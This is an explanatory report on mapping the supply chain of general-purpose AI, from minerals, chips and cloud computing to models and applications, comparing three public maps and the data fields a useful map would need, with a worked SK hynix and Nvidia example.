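# Mapping the supply chain of general-purpose AI in public: the data needed, the dependencies that matter, and the limits on disclosure

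## What is the supply chain behind general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is trained on broad data and can do many tasks and go into many products. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. The companies behind them buy chips, rent computing power, license or collect text and images, pay other firms to label data, and build on software that outsiders wrote. The supply chain of general-purpose AI consists of everyone who contributes, what they contribute, and the links between them, from mines and factories to the users of a finished product.

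This division of labour is fairly recent. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI Supply Chains* that in early machine learning a single organisation, and often a single researcher, collected the data, trained the model and tested it. Open datasets and paid labelling services split off the data work first. Researchers then learned to adapt existing models to new tasks, which spared many of them the cost of training from scratch, and after 2022 general-purpose models made adaptation the usual way to build an AI product. Hopkins and colleagues regard the change as a sign of a healthy industry, since specialists do the work more cheaply. The change also creates dependencies, which are links where one party could not carry on as before if another's supply stopped, changed or was tampered with.

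### One answer, traced upstream

Suppose a doctor finishes a consultation and asks a chatbot to summarise it. The company that sells the chatbot probably built it on an existing language model. In Hopkins and colleagues' example, the company takes another organisation's model and trains it further on records from two hospitals. The original is called the base model, and the result is a derived model. Each consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does.

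A company that builds an app on a general-purpose model may never hold the model's weights. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, those that query someone else's model through an interface (API), and those that a supplier builds or adapts for a customer. A company that only queries a model may have no staff who can assess the model's risks, and it cannot correct errors inside the model.

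A model's weights have to be run on a computer, which for large models is in a data centre, usually a cloud provider's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, had over 60% of the world cloud market on 2025 estimates, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The data centre needs electricity, cooling (often with water) and fibre connections. Above all it needs AI accelerators, chips designed for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of them but relies on a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, to produce them. In practice it uses the Taiwanese firm TSMC, whose leadership claimed in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology.

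An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the world's memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Foundries print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML buys optical parts from a subsidiary of the lens maker Carl Zeiss. All of these suppliers depend on silicon and other raw materials.

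Upstream means towards the source of an input, and downstream means towards its final user. A supplier's tier is the number of steps between it and a given buyer. On the simplest path from the app's maker, the developer of the base model is tier 1, the cloud provider tier 2, Nvidia tier 3, TSMC tier 4, ASML tier 5 and the Zeiss subsidiary tier 6. If the app's maker rented its own servers and ran the model there, the cloud provider would become tier 1 and each supplier behind it would also move up one tier, so a tier number means little without the buyer and the path.

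Some suppliers lie outside this path. The developer trained the base model on text it scraped, bought or licensed, and on examples that people were paid to write or label. Scale AI, a data company, has prepared training data for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Developers also depend on software. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming environment that lets AI programs use its chips, has become close to an industry standard. Frameworks, the toolkits developers use to write and train models, run on top of CUDA and depend on software from other suppliers. One analysis reported by Brown found that Google's TensorFlow framework depends on 97 Python modules, and another framework, Caffe, on more than 130 libraries.

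Researchers divide these inputs differently. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *The AI Supply Chain*, use five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. This division suits economists who want to study one market at a time, but it has no separate layer for software libraries. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2026), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, argue that the literature is ambiguous about what "AI supply chain" covers, and propose four connected spheres: infrastructure, preparation, deployment and e-waste. E-waste covers discarded hardware, which a scheme that ends with applications leaves out.

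### Organisations, components, sites

A supply-chain map records who supplies what to whom, in a form that people can search and analyse. It can show whose models need whose chips, whereas a diagram of layers shows only that models need chips. Such a map consists of nodes and links, and much confusion arises because authors use the nodes to represent quite different things.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses organisations as nodes and links two of them when one supplies, finances, owns, employs people from or works with the other. Hopkins and colleagues, a team that also includes Cen, use components as nodes. Each component is a model or a dataset, and a link from one to another means that somebody used the first to make the second. They call a component's immediate sources its parents, and all its direct and indirect sources its ancestors. A third kind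 of map uses mines, factories and data centres as nodes, and shows what people make in each place and where it goes next.

Take the doctor's chatbot again, and three things that might go wrong with it.

If a rival of the base model's developer buys a stake in the developer's data supplier, only a map of organisations would show the change. Something similar happened in June 2025, when Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI while Scale AI was preparing training data for Google. The deal did not immediately change the datasets or move anything from one site to another.

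The component map is the one to consult when somebody finds a flaw in a software library. Researchers whose work Brown describes showed that a reported vulnerability in numpy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, could crash TensorFlow applications that depended on the library. The maker of such an application very likely has no contract with numpy's maintainers and may not know that its product contains their code, so a map of business deals would not show the connection.

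A drought could force data centres in one region to cut back. The OECD cites research which found that American data centres often cluster in the same areas and that many draw on scarce water, particularly in the west. Whether a chatbot would go down depends on which building it runs in and whether the cloud provider can shift the work elsewhere. A map of organisations would not show this, because it represents each provider as a single node, however many buildings the provider runs. The provider's contracts and a record of the earlier models the chatbot was built from would not show it either.

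Confusing one map with another leads to mistakes. A cloud provider that buys accelerators from both Nvidia and its competitor AMD has two suppliers on the map of organisations. If TSMC's claim about its share is even roughly right, both suppliers' chips probably come from the same foundry, and the provider has far less protection against a stoppage there than having two suppliers would suggest.

### Why the chain has loops

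Companies in the AI supply chain can have several roles toward each other at once, so their dealings do not form a single line from mine to user. Microsoft, for example, has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. It also sells OpenAI computing power, and in October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion worth. Microsoft is a customer too, because it uses OpenAI's models in its own products, and a rival, because it develops its own models. The public documents that Cen and colleagues collected record an investment link between the two companies in 48 separate months from November 2022 on, and a supply link in 39 of them.

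Other loops are longer. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French model developer, for about 11% of the company, and the two agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products and operations. Chipmakers use ASML's machines to make the accelerators on which models such as Mistral's run. A company far upstream in the physical chain thus owns part of a company near the downstream end, and may come to depend on its models.

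Data also moves in loops. Hopkins and colleagues describe a language model whose customers use it to write articles; the developer later scrapes those articles from the web and trains the next version on them. If this happens often enough, the texts can become more and more alike, although a large inflow of other data may dampen the effect. The loop can also be more direct. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that providers of AI services typically use data from their customers' applications in production, which makes the customers suppliers too. The doctor's chatbot might therefore help train the model it depends on.

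Cen and colleagues note that upstream and downstream lose their clear meaning inside a loop. Some loops form simply because companies in an industry trade with one another. Others deserve suspicion. If one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first, each can appear more valuable without any new money from outside. These cases cannot be distinguished in a list of suppliers sorted by tier, because the list has no place for a company that is at two tiers at once, whereas a network can represent such a company.

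### Who can see the chain, and who answers for it

Early conceptual work on AI supply chains was motivated by concerns about accountability rather than shortages. Philosophers and lawyers had long discussed the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome and it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services have changed this problem. The people involved used to work mostly for one organisation, which perhaps bought in some finished parts. Now several organisations produce an outcome jointly, each controlling the part it provides as a service, and the participants and the data flows between them change constantly. Proposals that make one company document its own system therefore miss much of what determines the outcome.

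Cobbe and colleagues' most useful idea for mapping is the accountability horizon, the limit beyond which an actor in the chain cannot see. They write that an actor may have limited understanding of others only one or two steps away. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to a model before a user types a question. Several companies along a chain may each add their own, and each sees only what it wrote, even though all the instructions together shape the answer.

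Hopkins and colleagues define the horizon formally. If the maker of a component knows the component's ancestors only up to *m* steps back, links between more distant ancestors are hidden interactions. For instance, the app's maker might train a base model further on a dataset it believes is new to the model, without knowing that the dataset derives from one the model has already learned from. The product may then be overconfident on the overlapping cases, and its maker has no reason to test for that.

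Could each company simply ask its supplier, who would ask the next one? Hopkins and colleagues studied this for one kind of information, explanations of why a model made a prediction. Each model in a line of *d* models explains its own step, and the last developer combines the explanations. They prove that the expected squared error at the end of the line is at most

*C*^(*d*−1) × (error at the top) + a further term that also grows with *d*,

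where *C* depends on the models and on the noise in their explanations. With *C* above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks, explanations passed from model to model drifted away from those that an observer with access to the whole system would compute, and the drift grew with the depth and the width of the chain. The data were artificial, and a supplier's name survives retelling better than a statistical estimate does. But the cause of the trouble, that those downstream cannot inspect the original, applies to claims about suppliers too.

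*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists commercial secrecy as the most likely reason that knowledge of a risk stays with one member of the supply chain. It adds that openness alone would not help in two cases, since the member may not know it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies are used together. Brown proposes that regulators assign duties by asking what each actor can disclose, who has the best incentive to deal with a risk, who is best placed to do so, and how far contracts can settle the matter. Regulators need to know who the actors are to answer any of these questions.

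### What a public map is for

A map of the chain has four main uses:

- **Preparing for shortages.** A buyer who knows which foundry or data centre stands several tiers back can look for a substitute before a stoppage.
- **Finding who is exposed to a compromised component.** When someone discovers a flaw in a library or tampering in a dataset, the map gives the list of people to warn. Brown notes that developers may have no record of who has downloaded and used their models.
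- **Assigning responsibility for harm.** Courts and regulators can see who contributed to a system and who could have prevented the damage.
- **Overseeing market power.** Competition authorities can see where supply has narrowed to a few firms, and where a supplier owns part of its customer.

Deciding which dependencies on the list deserve attention first also requires a measure of criticality, which is the harm a failure would cause, given how likely that failure is and how quickly a replacement could be found.

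Companies and governments already hold a good part of the information. A company knows its own contracts, and often little beyond them. Governments know some layers much better than others. The OECD observes that competition authorities have studied cloud computing in far more depth than the rest of AI infrastructure, and that there is little public information on market shares in chip packaging. A public map would combine what companies and governments know and make it available to people outside the contracts, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot, a small software firm without the bargaining power to question Nvidia, or a regulator in another country. Outsiders could also correct the map. Cen and colleagues built theirs only from public documents, such as news articles, press releases and company blogs, so that any reader could check a link against its source, accepting that private deals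 would be missing.

Publication does not by itself make anyone act. Brown recounts a 2021 Brazilian police investigation that found that a company had been taking illegally mined gold from the land of the Kayapó, an indigenous people, since 2015, and that the gold may have ended up in phones, tablets and game consoles. The technology companies whose products may have contained the gold had supplier codes of conduct throughout that period.

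## What do the existing public maps show?

Researchers began publishing maps of the AI supply chain only a few years ago. In 2023 Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others released Ecosystem Graphs, which shows the dependencies among foundation models, datasets, tasks and organisations. Bommasani and Liang later joined Cen and colleagues' larger project. Another group mapped about two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Cen and colleagues note that such work often covers only one platform, one family of models or one point in time.

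Three works from 2026 are broader. Cen and colleagues recorded dealings between thousands of organisations. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how few suppliers there are at each step from minerals to models. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, identified which countries take part in each step and which steps their policies overlook.

The maps show very different levels of supplier concentration, mostly because of what was counted in each. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), where 1 means a single supplier and values near 0 mean many small ones, computing hardware scores 0.054 in Cen and colleagues' data. Akimitsu gives 0.417 for high-bandwidth memory, 0.81 for advanced packaging and 1 for extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

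### A map built from the news

Cen and colleagues began with 36 organisations that provide large models. For each organisation and each month since November 2022, their program runs eight Google searches. It combines the organisation's name with each of two sets of keywords, one including "partnership" and "agreement" and the other including "deal", "investment" and "licensing". It searches for each combination on the whole web and on three news sites (TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance). It collects at most 60 results per organisation per month.

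The search terms bias the map toward alliances and investments, which companies announce. None of the terms concerns orders or suppliers, and companies rarely issue a press release about a routine order of memory chips. The searches are also in English and run from San Francisco.

A language model then reads every page twice and lists the pairs of organisations that the page connects. For each pair, it writes a one-sentence description and copies a supporting quotation. It later labels the type of relationship (such as supply, investment, partnership or regulation), its direction, and whether it is planned, established or over. The collection now draws on more than 13,000 documents.

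For their analysis, Cen and colleagues merged related names, so DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google. They removed organisations that appear in fewer than three records, and counted all reports of the same kind of link between two organisations in one month as one link. This left a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, some of which are only planned. For example, one record describes a plan by ByteDance to buy about $14 billion of Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia is allowed to sell them in China.

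To test the records' accuracy, Cen and colleagues drew 50 at random and compared five fields with the source: the page's title, the two names, the type of relationship and its status. All five matched in 45 records. One record listed an investment as planned when, according to the article, it was complete. The reviewers could not check the other four because two links were dead, one page had changed and one was in Russian.

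One error in 46 checkable records is a good result, but a sample this small is also compatible with a true error rate of around 11%. The check did not cover the direction of the links, although part of the later analysis depends on it. It also covered only links the program had found, so nobody knows what share of publicly reported deals the program missed.

### Who ranks highest

An organisation's degree is the number of links it has. Its betweenness is the share of the shortest paths between other organisations that run through it, so a high value suggests that it acts as a go-between. Google ranks highest on both measures, with a degree of 1,345 and a betweenness of 0.163. Nvidia is second (1,163 and 0.120), followed by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in that order on both.

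Neither measure distinguishes a supplier from a customer. For that, Cen and colleagues use SpringRank, a method that gives every organisation a score *s* for how far upstream it is. It treats each supply link as a spring that tries to hold the supplier exactly one unit above its customer. The method picks the scores that make

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − 1)²

as small as possible, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the links from supplier *i* to customer *j*. In a straight chain of three companies the scores lie one unit apart. If the last company also supplies the first, with links of equal weight, the springs cancel out and all three get the same score. SpringRank can therefore cope with the loops that defeat a list of tiers.

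The scores produce a very different list, with TSMC the most upstream at 1.60. Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom follow, all of which supply chips or computing power. The most downstream entries are buyers: the United States, India, American federal agencies, the American military, Uber and Salesforce.

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues turn to the HHI, which is the sum of the squared shares of everyone in a market:

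HHI = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is a company's share. Four companies with a quarter each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies, 4. Market studies ordinarily use shares of sales, but Cen and colleagues have no sales figures, so they use each company's share of the monthly links. They obtain 0.054 for computing hardware, 0.036 for models and 0.026 for data. The hardware slice contains 740 companies, but its index is what about 18 equally active companies would produce. They conclude that the chain is highly concentrated and becoming more so.

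### How far to trust the rankings

Cen and colleagues warn that their list of 36 starting points skews every ranking. All fifteen organisations with the highest degree were on that list. When only supply links are counted, DeepSeek and Together AI replace two of the fifteen, and both were also on the list. The program searched for the 36 names every month for four years and found other organisations only when they appeared in an article about one of the 36. Snowflake, a data company, ranks eighth, and its own website is among the ten most frequent sources of pages. Snowflake is unlikely to matter more to AI than TSMC, which is missing from the fifteen.

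Press coverage skews them further. Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, the three sites that the program searches by name, account for about 45% of the extracted relationships. About 80% of the monthly links rest on one document, so one careless article or boastful press release is enough to create a link. Links with only one source can still be true. For example, Concord Music Group's copyright suit against Anthropic in January 2026 appears only once in that month's documents.

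More coverage does not always settle the facts either. In February 2026, 31 documents from 13 publishers described Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. Some reported a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive called "never a commitment", and others reported a deal for roughly $20 billion. The network shows an investment link between the two companies regardless of which account is correct.

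These counts do not reflect the volume of trade. The network counts investment, partnership and supply separately in every month in which they appear, so Microsoft and OpenAI alone account for at least 134 monthly links. Corning's multibillion-dollar contract to supply Amazon's data centres with optical fibre counts the same in the month of its announcement as any small sale. A supplier that signs one enormous contract and then delivers for ten years without further announcements will hardly register.

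Paths through the network are less reliable than single links. Cen and colleagues rank organisations by how many others lie within two steps downstream, and Nvidia leads with 1,817. In one of their example paths, OpenAI supplies models to ByteDance, and ByteDance supplies a model to OMODA & JAECOO, a car brand. The car's assistant runs on Seed, ByteDance's own model, so the path is not evidence that the car depends on OpenAI. In another example, Scale AI supplies Meta, and Meta supplies the news site TechCrunch, but Meta supplied only a statement to a reporter about how it uses photographs for training.

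The two-step count also combines links that point in opposite directions. A supply link points from supplier to customer, but a link that the language model labels as a one-sided dependency points from user to provider. SK Hynix supplies Nvidia with memory and uses Nvidia's software to simulate its factories, so both links point from SK Hynix to Nvidia, even though SK Hynix is the supplier in the first and the user in the second. The SpringRank scores avoid this problem because they use only supply links.

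The SpringRank ranking also has a gap. ASML is not among the six most upstream organisations, although it supplies TSMC. The ranking covers only organisations whose links have a total weight of at least 50, and ASML may have fallen below that threshold or scored less than Broadcom's 1.14. Cen and colleagues do not say which. Either way, the likely cause is the search, because ASML sells to chipmakers and articles about its sales seldom mention a model developer. Nvidia is also missing from the six, even though companies such as Crusoe and IREN fill their data centres largely with its chips.

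These omissions matter most when looking for chokepoints, the points in a chain with so few suppliers that losing one affects most of what lies downstream. Cen and colleagues sort the network into clusters of organisations that deal mainly with each other, then count each organisation's links outside its own cluster. In computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 such links, AMD has 48 and TSMC has 27, which puts TSMC in eighth place. Yet TSMC claims that almost every AI accelerator uses its technology. Counting links will tend to miss a sole supplier with a handful of large customers, because it has few links however much those customers depend on it.

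The concentration figures need similar care. Cen and colleagues take the index to be 1 for a monopoly, but their method cannot produce that value. It splits each link equally between the two companies it connects, so no company's share of the total can exceed one half. If one company supplied all the others and nobody else traded, it would hold half, its customers would split the rest, and the index would be just over 0.25. A score of 0.054 is therefore closer to monopoly than it looks. Cen and colleagues also expect that the index would be higher if it were based on shares of revenue.

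Their claim that concentration is rising is weaker. It rests on two other measures: the Gini coefficient (0 when all companies have equally many links, near 1 when one has almost all) and the share of links held by the top tenth of companies. Both tend to rise when a map adds many new companies with a single link each, and the number of companies did grow. Cen and colleagues also report that 1 divided by the HHI trended upward, which would mean that concentration fell, so the direction of the trend remains unclear.

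The individual links are the most reliable part of this map, since each comes with a date, a quotation and a source that anyone can open while the page exists. The broad division between chip and infrastructure suppliers upstream and governments and corporate buyers downstream is also believable, because it does not depend on any one score. A small group of companies clearly does deal with nearly every part of the industry, but the order within that group, the list of chokepoints and the level of the HHI reflect what the press covers at least as much as who depends on whom.

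### Concentration at each step

Akimitsu measures how evenly each market is divided, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and leaves out the links between companies. The market shares come from public statistics and market analysts. Akimitsu multiplies the HHI by 10,000, as US competition authorities do, but the table below uses the scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the authorities consider a market above 0.18 highly concentrated.

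| Step | Whose shares | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | Companies | 19% | 0.115 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Companies | 63% (top three) | 0.141 |
| Chip-design software | Companies | 74% (top three) | 0.203 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | about 57% | 0.417 |
| Advanced packaging | Companies | 90% | 0.810 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Companies | 100% | 1.000 |
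| Copper mining | Countries | 23% | 0.121 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% | 0.624 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% | 0.810 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% | 0.980 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration increases further up the supply chain, while public debate focuses on model developers, where concentration is lowest. Competition authorities can do little about the upstream steps, most of which are abroad. Governments instead use export controls and subsidies to compete over them.

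When a source names only some suppliers and groups the rest, Akimitsu squares the named shares and omits the remainder, so the true index can only be higher. For packaging, cobalt, rare earths and graphite, the published index is exactly the square of the leader's share (0.9² = 0.81), so it gives no information beyond that share. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, although one company has about 86% of the market and the same method would yield at least 0.74.

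Part of the rise in concentration from models to minerals comes from a change of unit. The table switches partway from companies to countries, and a country usually contains several companies. Models look more concentrated when counted by country. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 leading models and American ones 68, according to figures that Akimitsu takes from Epoch AI, a research institute that also tracks chips and data centres. Those two shares alone give a concentration index of 0.40, well above copper refining (0.258) and not so far below cobalt mining (0.556). Akimitsu points out the contrast between companies and countries in the model layer, but this contrast also weakens the headline finding of a steady rise towards the source.

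The figure for models is also the least reliable in the table. It describes one day's traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese models drew about 66% of that traffic. It excludes people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app, and Akimitsu accepts that it is not a full count of model use. By revenue, models might well be more concentrated than cloud computing.

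The middle of the table is more reliable because the shares from cloud infrastructure to lithography all belong to companies. The index rises from 0.141 to 1 across these steps, and here Akimitsu finds concentration that Cen and colleagues' counts obscured. The two hardware figures differ so much because Cen and colleagues pool everyone with a reported hardware deal, including customers, whereas Akimitsu takes one step at a time and counts only those who can perform it. The 740 companies with hardware deals don't give someone who needs a lithography machine more suppliers to choose from.

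The HHI measures market concentration, so it does not capture constraints that have other causes. Akimitsu gives no HHI for electricity because the constraint is a wait of about five years to connect a new power plant to the American grid, no matter how many companies want to build one.

Akimitsu also asks what a concentrated supplier can do to the firms downstream. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. If it were a thousandth of the cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by about 0.1%. The danger is instead that the supply stops. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

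Geology explains little of this concentration. China has about 1% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. In every case where Akimitsu found figures, reserves were more widely spread than mining, and mining more widely than refining. A country that wants a second source could therefore build one, but new refineries take years, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.

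### What countries hold and what their policies name

Liu and Turobov, of the University of Cambridge, record which elements of the AI supply chain each of 47 countries and territories supplies, information that neither of the previous maps gives governments. Their framework has 14 layers and 137 elements, each a separate input, service or condition, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. By contrast, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, explain market power using five layers, one of which covers all hardware.

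The maps record a country's position in the supply chain in two ways. A country holds a headquarters-linked position if a company based there supplies an element of the chain, wherever the factory is. It holds a territorial position if the element is mined, made or delivered on its soil, whoever the owner is. Switzerland holds nine headquarters-linked positions but only one territorial position. Vietnam holds one headquarters-linked position and four territorial ones, including chip assembly and testing.

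The distinction affects what a government can do. An earthquake or a power cut in Vietnam would interrupt the work there, even though foreign companies own much of it. Swiss law applies to the head office of a company with plants abroad, but Swiss emergency planners cannot help those plants. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of position amounts to government control. A map of organisations, such as Cen and colleagues' map, cannot show the distinction.

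Liu and Turobov then compared these holdings with 117 policy and regulatory documents, mostly national, with some from the EU and the OECD. The analysis first appeared in *The invisible AI supply chain*, a policy paper from the same Cambridge group. About a third of all references in the documents concern four of the 137 elements: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules about where data may be held, and national or specialised datasets. About 45 elements, a third of the total, do not appear in any document. Policymakers tend to mention finished products and funding, and to leave out materials, chip design, packaging and networking equipment.

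This fits Akimitsu's complaint that public debate focuses on the wrong end of the chain, and it comes from different evidence. But a material's absence from the 117 documents does not prove that governments neglect it, since a ministry may deal with helium or graphite in a mining strategy that never mentions AI. A country's policies may also name far more elements than the country holds. India's policies mention eight elements related to skilled workers, which does not by itself mean that India holds eight positions.

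The number of positions a country holds does not show how large they are. A country holds one position for an element whether it has several suppliers or one small producer. By Akimitsu's figures, Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, but it would hold the same position for that step if it made 2%. The count also depends on how finely the framework divides an activity, so a country that specialises in a finely divided area will seem to take part more broadly than one whose speciality the framework treats as one element.

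The three maps can partly fill each other's gaps. Someone worried about packaging could find TSMC's market share in Akimitsu, TSMC's reported customers in Cen and colleagues' data, and the other countries that do similar work in Liu and Turobov. None of the three shows how much each customer buys, from which plant, or how long its stocks would last.

| Map | Unit | Source of data | What it cannot show |
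|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Organisations, and the reported links between them | News articles, press releases and company blogs, found through 36 model providers | Volumes, private deals, individual sites, and suppliers that the press rarely mentions alongside a model provider |
| Akimitsu | Market shares at each step, by company or by country | Official statistics, industry bodies and market analysts | Who supplies whom, and how quickly a buyer could switch |
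| Liu and Turobov | Countries, and the elements they supply or name in policy | Records of company headquarters and places of production, and 117 policy documents | The size of each contribution, links between particular companies, and individual factories |

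## What would a map have to record?

Suppose a fire stops production at a memory chip plant. To tell which AI companies will suffer, someone would need to know who buys from the plant, how much they buy, and how long they could manage without it. None of the public maps records these facts. A useful map entry would have ten fields: the legal identity and owner of both parties, the item supplied, the quantity or share, the place of production, the start and end dates, the available substitutes, the time needed to switch, the stock held, the source, and the level of confidence in the entry.

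The records that Cen and colleagues publish cover about half of these, including a grade for the evidence (explicit, strongly implied or implied). They have no fields for quantity, site, substitutes, switching time or stock. News articles seldom mention these details.

### What goes wrong without each field

A map has to record who owns each supplier, because otherwise two subsidiaries of one company look independent. It also has to record the exact item supplied, or a reader could mistake a company that makes ordinary server memory for an alternative supplier to an accelerator designer who needs HBM. Quantities are needed to distinguish a trial order from one the buyer depends on. If the map gives a share, it has to state whether that is a share of the seller's sales or the buyer's supply, because the same trade can be a small part of the first and most of the second. The place of production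 needs its own field because, as Liu and Turobov found, it can differ from the owner's country.

Entries also go out of date quickly. *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level* (Reisch, Borsos and Thurner, 2025) tracks trade between Hungarian companies from 2014 to 2022 using their value-added tax (VAT) reports. On average, 55% of the supply links in one year were gone the next. In the more stable part of the network, the links with the highest volume had a 98.8% chance of surviving each month, or about 87% over a year, while the smallest had a 61.4% chance each month. Big contracts for AI chips probably resemble the high-volume links, but an undated entry for an average supplier is more likely wrong than right after a year.

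Substitutes, switching time and stock only help in combination. Say a buyer uses *u* units a week, and a supplier that provides a share *q* of them fails. If the buyer has *S* units in stock, it can carry on as before for *S*/(*qu*) weeks. If a replacement takes *T* weeks, the shortage lasts

*T* − *S*/(*qu*)

weeks, or does not happen if this is negative. A company that uses 1,000 memory stacks a week, gets half of them from the failed supplier and has 4,000 in stock can hold out for 8 weeks. With a replacement 30 weeks away, it then runs at half its normal output for 22 weeks. Nobody can do this sum with one of the four numbers missing.

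The source and the confidence grade let a reader check an entry and decide how much to rely on it.

### The record for SK hynix and Nvidia

International accounting rules require a company to report any customer that brings in at least 10% of its revenue, but let it withhold the customer's name. SK hynix sold 34.98 trillion won ($26.2 billion) of products to its largest customer in the first nine months of 2026, which was 14.8% of its revenue. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* describes this customer as "presumed to be Nvidia".

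Other reports drop the "presumed". TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, noted that SK hynix had not named the customer and that the identification came from industry insiders. TrendForce (2026) repeated a Korean newspaper's figure of 17.6 trillion won in sales to Nvidia for the first half of 2026, without any such warning. The identification is very likely right, but a map that copied the later article would record an inference as a fact.

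The two figures also show how quickly an entry goes out of date. If the customer is the same in both, it spent about 17.4 trillion won in the third quarter, nearly as much as in the first half. A year earlier, it accounted for 27% of SK hynix's sales. Its purchases have since doubled, but SK hynix's total sales grew faster, so a map that recorded only the share would show the link weakening.

The 14.8% figure measures how much SK hynix depends on Nvidia, across all products. Anyone worried about the supply of accelerators needs to know instead what share of Nvidia's HBM comes from SK hynix. The nearest public figure is SK hynix's share of the whole HBM market, which TrendForce projected at 52.3% for 2025. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian news report, cites data from the bank Nomura putting that share at almost half. Nvidia's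 reliance on SK hynix could be well above or below these figures.

Samsung and Micron also make HBM, so the substitutes field could list both, but in August 2025 Samsung was still struggling to pass Nvidia's checks on a 12-layer version of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Even an approved second supplier is not much use in an emergency if it has already promised its output to others. Samsung has effectively sold out its HBM for 2027, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK hynix has little left to sell before 2030.

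The table gives the record as an outsider could write it at the end of 2026, and what the two companies could add.

| Field | With public information only | Status | In the complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and owner | SK hynix Inc., part of South Korea's SK Group | Public | The subsidiary that signs the contract and sends the invoice |
| Buyer and owner | Nvidia, presumably | Estimated | The Nvidia company that orders, and the packaging plant that takes delivery |
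| Item | HBM, probably with other memory | Estimated | Generation and number of layers for each order |
| Quantity | 34.98 trillion won for all products, January to September 2026 | Public, except for the customer's name | Stacks delivered each quarter |
| Share of Nvidia's supply | SK hynix has about half of the HBM market | Estimated | SK hynix's share of Nvidia's HBM purchases |
| Place of production | SK hynix is expanding output at its M15X plant, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) | Plant public, its customers secret | The plant behind each delivery |
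| Dates | HBM4 shipments to "key customers" from the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce; long-term contracts of up to five years | Public in outline | Start, end and cancellation terms of Nvidia's contract |
| Substitutes | Samsung and Micron | Names public, spare capacity estimated | The products Nvidia has approved, and how much each maker could spare |
| Time to switch | Unknown; SK hynix (2026) mentions only a "long lead time" for new plants | Secret | Weeks to approve and to deliver a replacement |
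| Stock held | Only company-wide inventories in the accounts | Secret | Stacks held by SK hynix, Nvidia and the packager |
| Source | Company reports, news and analysts | Public | Contract and delivery records |
| Confidence | High that the link exists, moderate for the amount, low for Nvidia's reliance | Mapmaker's judgement | High, if an outsider has checked the records |

The public half shows whether the two companies trade and roughly how much one pays the other. It lacks three of the four numbers needed for the shortage calculation, and the fourth, the share, is a guess.

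### One company under several names

Even the first line of the table is hard to fill in, because one company can include several legal entities. SK hynix Inc. is registered in South Korea, and its American sales subsidiary is registered separately in the United States. Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Earned 66 Trillion Won in U.S. Last Year* gives the subsidiary's 2025 sales as 58.7 trillion won, about 60% of the whole company's. A Korean filing may therefore name the parent where an American invoice names the subsidiary. If a map records the two as unrelated companies, SK hynix's biggest customer will appear to be an American memory dealer. If it includes both the parent's sales to the subsidiary and the subsidiary's sales to Nvidia in the total, it counts the same memory twice.

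Cen and colleagues' documents contained 15,406 different names. A program matched similar spellings and the researchers grouped obviously related names, which left about 9,700 organisations. They conclude that nobody can remove every duplicate, because there is no agreed definition of an organisation. Whether Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Alphabet are one node or three depends on the question. A competition authority would want them together, while someone tracing an outage would want Google Cloud separate. The public dataset therefore keeps the names as they appear in the documents, so users can merge them differently.

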